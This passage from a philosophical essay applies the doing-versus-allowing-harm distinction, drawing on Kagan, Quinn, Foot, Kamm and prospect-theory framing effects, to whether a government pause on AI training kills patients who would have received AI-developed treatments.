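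Shelly Kagan argues that such tests fail. He imagines a king whose younger brother has squandered his inheritance and begs him for food. The king refuses and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test implies that the king did the harm, when clearly he only allowed it.

Using the agent's absence as the baseline works no better. In another of Howard-Snyder's examples, Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death, but a colleague would have done the same if Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat. By this test, Franz only allows the death. Alan Donagan proposed asking what would have happened if the agent had left nature alone, perhaps by being asleep. Bennett objected with the case of Henry, whose hand will jerk and set off an alarm unless he suppresses a spasm. By Donagan's test, suppressing the spasm counts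 as keeping the alarm silent, but Henry seems only to refrain from setting it off.

Finally, Kagan considers removing only the agent's particular reaction. But if a bystander had reacted differently instead of watching Maude drown, she would have lived. Every case of allowing harm would then count as a case of doing harm.

These failures give good reason to doubt that any default is principled, and they count against theories of doing and allowing harm that need one. Anyone who uses such a theory to say that a pause kills patients should explain why the right comparison is a government that takes no action. Foot and Quinn do not define the distinction by a default, so this objection does not apply to their theories, though others do.

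### Whether the distinction only reflects gains and losses

The argument about arbitrariness would be much stronger if the moral difference between doing and allowing came from the difference between losses and missed gains. In *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998), Tamara Horowitz argued that prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose, can explain the intuitions behind the distinction between doing and allowing. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a neutral reference outcome, which can depend on how the choice is worded.

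The wording of a choice can strongly affect what people prefer. In Tversky and Kahneman's (1981) experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, the share who preferred the sure option to the gamble fell from 72% to 22% when the sure option was described as 400 deaths instead of 200 people saved.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explain these choices by holding that the value people place on a gain or loss grows more slowly than the gain or loss itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving 200 people feels worth 10 and saving 600 feels worth 25. A one-third chance of saving 600 is then worth about 8.3, so people prefer to save 200 for certain. If 400 deaths feel like −20 and 600 like −25, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.7, so people prefer the gamble to 400 certain deaths.

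Horowitz applied prospect theory to a pair of cases from Quinn. In one, a rescuer can save either five people from drowning or one person somewhere else. In the other, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. It seems right to save the five in the first case and wrong in the second. Quinn explains the difference by arguing that killing is harder to justify than letting die. Horowitz suggests that we treat a drowning person's death as the neutral outcome, so failing to save them is a missed gain, but treat the trapped person's survival as neutral, so killing them is a loss. If losses weigh more than missed gains, the cases will seem different even to people who draw no moral distinction between doing and allowing.

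A similar explanation fits the argument about the pause well. Those who say the government kills the patients may be treating recovery as the neutral baseline, and those who say it fails to save them may be treating illness as the baseline, in which case they disagree about wording.

The disease experiment supports only part of this explanation. It shows that wording can change the reference outcome, but it doesn't show that losses weigh more than gains, because each group of participants compared gains with gains or losses with losses. The explanation also requires losses to weigh much more. If saving five people feels four times as good as saving one, killing one to save five will seem wrong only if a loss counts more than four times as heavily as a gain. If a loss counted three times as heavily, killing the trapped person would still seem better than letting the five drown, though by a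 smaller margin than in the other case.

The participants may also have been judging different situations, because they were not told whether the 600 people were already ill. Some may have imagined a vaccine when they read about people being saved, and a treatment for dying patients when they read about deaths.

Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, examines whether findings like these matter to moral theory. In later work she tries to hold losses constant with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antidote. Poisonous snakes will soon reach the town and kill everyone unprotected. One healthy person is blocking the road, and the driver can arrive in time only by running that person over. All six are healthy now, so they all face a loss, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one.

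This is a good reply if we take everyone's present health as the neutral outcome. A defender of Horowitz could say that we don't. The disease experiment moved people's reference outcome with one or two words, and a story about driving people to hospital for an antidote may lead us to see the five as needing rescue. To answer this, Kamm would need evidence of how people see the five.

Kamm also thinks that the wording does not change the correct baseline for doing and allowing. Except where several causes would each have been enough, the baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. Without the order, the companies would carry on and the patients would live. Colombo objects that Kamm's confidence depends on already accepting a particular account of the distinction. Colombo still considers the distinction a useful guide to when people are especially responsible for harm, but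 a less reliable one when cases are unusual or short on detail. A year without large training runs would be very unusual, and many descriptions of it leave out who would have developed the treatments and who would have paid for them.

In *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, Van Roojen (1999) replies that Horowitz misunderstands how reflection on our intuitions contributes to moral thinking. People can ask whether the feature that produced an intuition deserves any weight. Once they learn that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same result, they can see that the wording shouldn't matter. But they may well still object to driving over the trapped person after learning that they object because it would be killing.

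This reply seems right about method, but it helps only people who have done the reflecting. An opponent of the pause could try describing it both as taking a cure from patients and as delaying a cure that nobody has yet. If the order to pause seems like killing under only one description, the intuition probably comes from the framing. If it seems like killing under both, the opponent still needs to say which feature of the order makes it killing.

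### Reversing the classification

Suppose that the government does harm to the 1,000 patients by ordering a stop. Now suppose that it could instead launch a programme to speed up AI, which would save another 1,000 patients, but decides not to, and they die. If deaths from a missed treatment are harms in the first case, they are also harms in the second. But the government allows the second group's deaths under all the theories above, because it does not start or sustain anything that kills them.

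So a person can oppose the pause as doing harm without having to support the programme. The reversal test covers only claims about overall consequences, so it doesn't apply to this position. The person also doesn't have to give special weight to bringing about benefits. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Mogensen and MacAskill's view that doing good, unlike doing harm, has no special moral significance. But an opponent who says only that a pause is bad because 1,000 people would die is appealing to overall consequences, and must explain why the 1,000 people whom acceleration would save don't count equally in its favour.

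The distinction between doing and allowing harm also has to apply to the people whom AI puts at risk. A company that releases a system and causes a fatal accident starts a harmful sequence, even if the accident was not certain to happen. Similarly, someone who puts small amounts of poison in another person's meals has killed the victim if the victim dies, even if the victim had a 20% chance of surviving.

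The company also can't easily excuse itself by pointing to the patients it wants to save. Quinn imagines passengers on a train who want to rescue people drowning further along the line. Somebody is tied to the track ahead, and the passengers could stop the train, but they let it run on so that they can reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks that they kill the person on the track, although they do nothing, because the train acts for them. A company that lets an automated training run continue for the sake of future cures is in much the same position if the run causes an accident. Foot adds that even parents, who have the strictest duty to feed their children, may not commit murder to get them food.

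A government that leaves the company alone allows the accident deaths. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore seems to give the company a stronger reason to stop than the numbers alone would and, on Quinn's or McMahan's account, to give the government a reason not to make the company stop.

In one of Foot's examples, several dangerously ill people can survive only if somebody kills a healthy man and makes a serum from his body. Suppose a company is about to do this and the police prevent it. The police's action leads to the ill people's deaths but doesn't wrong them, because nobody was entitled to be saved in that way. If training the new models would wrongly endanger other people, the patients have no stronger complaint against the order than the ill people have against the police. So the patients' complaint depends first on whether it would be wrong for the AI company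 to continue training.

Whether an act must meet the stricter standard for doing harm can depend on how its risk is spread. Mogensen and MacAskill point out that almost anything people do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is always harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently be as passive as possible. One way to avoid this conclusion is to apply the stricter standard only when an act, judged in advance, raises somebody's risk of harm.

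Suppose 10,000 people in a country of a million are ill. Continuing gives each of them a 10% chance of being saved and gives everyone a 0.05% chance of dying in an accident, which yields the 1,000 patients saved and the 500 expected accident deaths. The 990,000 healthy people face more risk than before and get nothing in return, so the stricter standard applies. Now suppose instead that nobody is ill yet and the disease is equally likely to strike anyone. Each person has a 0.1% chance of being saved by the treatment and a 0.05% chance of dying in an accident. Continuing lowers everyone's overall risk of dying, so the company has a much better defence, though the totals are the same.

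### From the label to the verdict

Even if we agreed that the order does harm, we would still have to ask how much it matters that it does harm rather than allows it. James Rachels compares Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Kagan replies that a factor can matter in one pair of cases and make no difference in another, because a moral factor need not add the same amount in every case.

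Quinn instead holds that the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how much justification an act needs, and that an unjustified failure to help can be as bad as an unjustified killing. He compares people's right to keep strangers out of their homes with their right to keep the police out. The police need less justification to enter, but if they enter without it, they act at least as badly as a stranger would. On this view, a government that ought to have stopped a dangerous training run cannot excuse itself by saying that it only allowed the resulting accident.

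Whether the order is described as doing harm or allowing it rarely changes the verdict when one option leads to many more deaths than the other. In the original example, the order prevents 500 accident deaths but results in the deaths of 1,000 untreated patients, so it is hard to defend under either description unless accident deaths count for more. If only five patients died as a result, many people who accept the distinction would support the order even if they thought the government was doing harm, though someone who regards the distinction as an absolute limit would not.

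Whether the order does harm or only allows it matters in the cases in between. Suppose the order leads to the deaths of 300 patients and prevents 500 accident deaths. If the government only allows the patients to die, it is choosing which group to help, and should normally choose the larger one. If it does harm to them, the order resembles killing three people to save five, which most supporters of the distinction between doing and allowing harm reject. When the numbers are equal, the distinction may be all that matters. Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading towards five people, which a bystander could turn towards five others. It seems clear that the bystander must not turn it, though someone who saw no difference between doing and allowing harm would be indifferent.

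The baseline can therefore affect whether a pause counts as doing harm or allowing it only if the correct theory makes that label depend on the baseline, as the tests that Kagan criticises do. Even then, the label can change the verdict only if the numbers are close enough for it to matter. Someone who counts losses more heavily than gains can still reach different verdicts from different baselines, but for reasons unrelated to whether the government does harm or allows it.

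People's moral judgement of an act can also affect whether they classify it as doing or allowing harm. Cushman and colleagues found experimental evidence of this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who already thinks a pause would be wrong may therefore call it killing, and then choose the expected course of AI as the baseline because it supports that label. To check for this, researchers could describe the same order to two groups, tell one that it would prevent 5,000 accident deaths and the other that it would prevent none, and ask both whether the government killed the patients. The patients die in the same way in both versions, so if the second group said yes more often, moral disapproval would be affecting the label.
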